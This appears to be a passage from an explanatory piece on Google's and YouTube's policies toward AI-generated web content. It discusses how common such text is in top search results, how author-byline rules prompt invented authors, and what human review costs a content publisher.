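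A ban on AI text would affect far more publishers. Judging by the figures in Position Zéro's *Google pénalise-t-il le contenu IA ?* (2026), 45% of the pages Ahrefs could test in Google's top three positions had at least a fifth of their text flagged as AI-generated. Google (2023) permits AI text unless its main purpose is to manipulate rankings. YouTube assured worried creators that they could still earn money from original work made with AI tools, according to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes*.

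Rules can also encourage new kinds of deception. In its *Discover content policies*, Google asks news sites for clear bylines and author information, which gives sites without writers a reason to invent authors. Position Zéro reports that in October 2026 Google added invented author profiles to its examples of deceptive practices.

The same guidance calls it "critical" that a person check AI-generated text before publication, including headlines and image descriptions. Five minutes of checking by someone paid $20 an hour costs $1.67. At two cents per view, a four-cent article would then need about 85 views to break even instead of two. An honest publisher would pay for the check, but a pipeline operator could skip it and claim otherwise, and Google could judge only the finished page.
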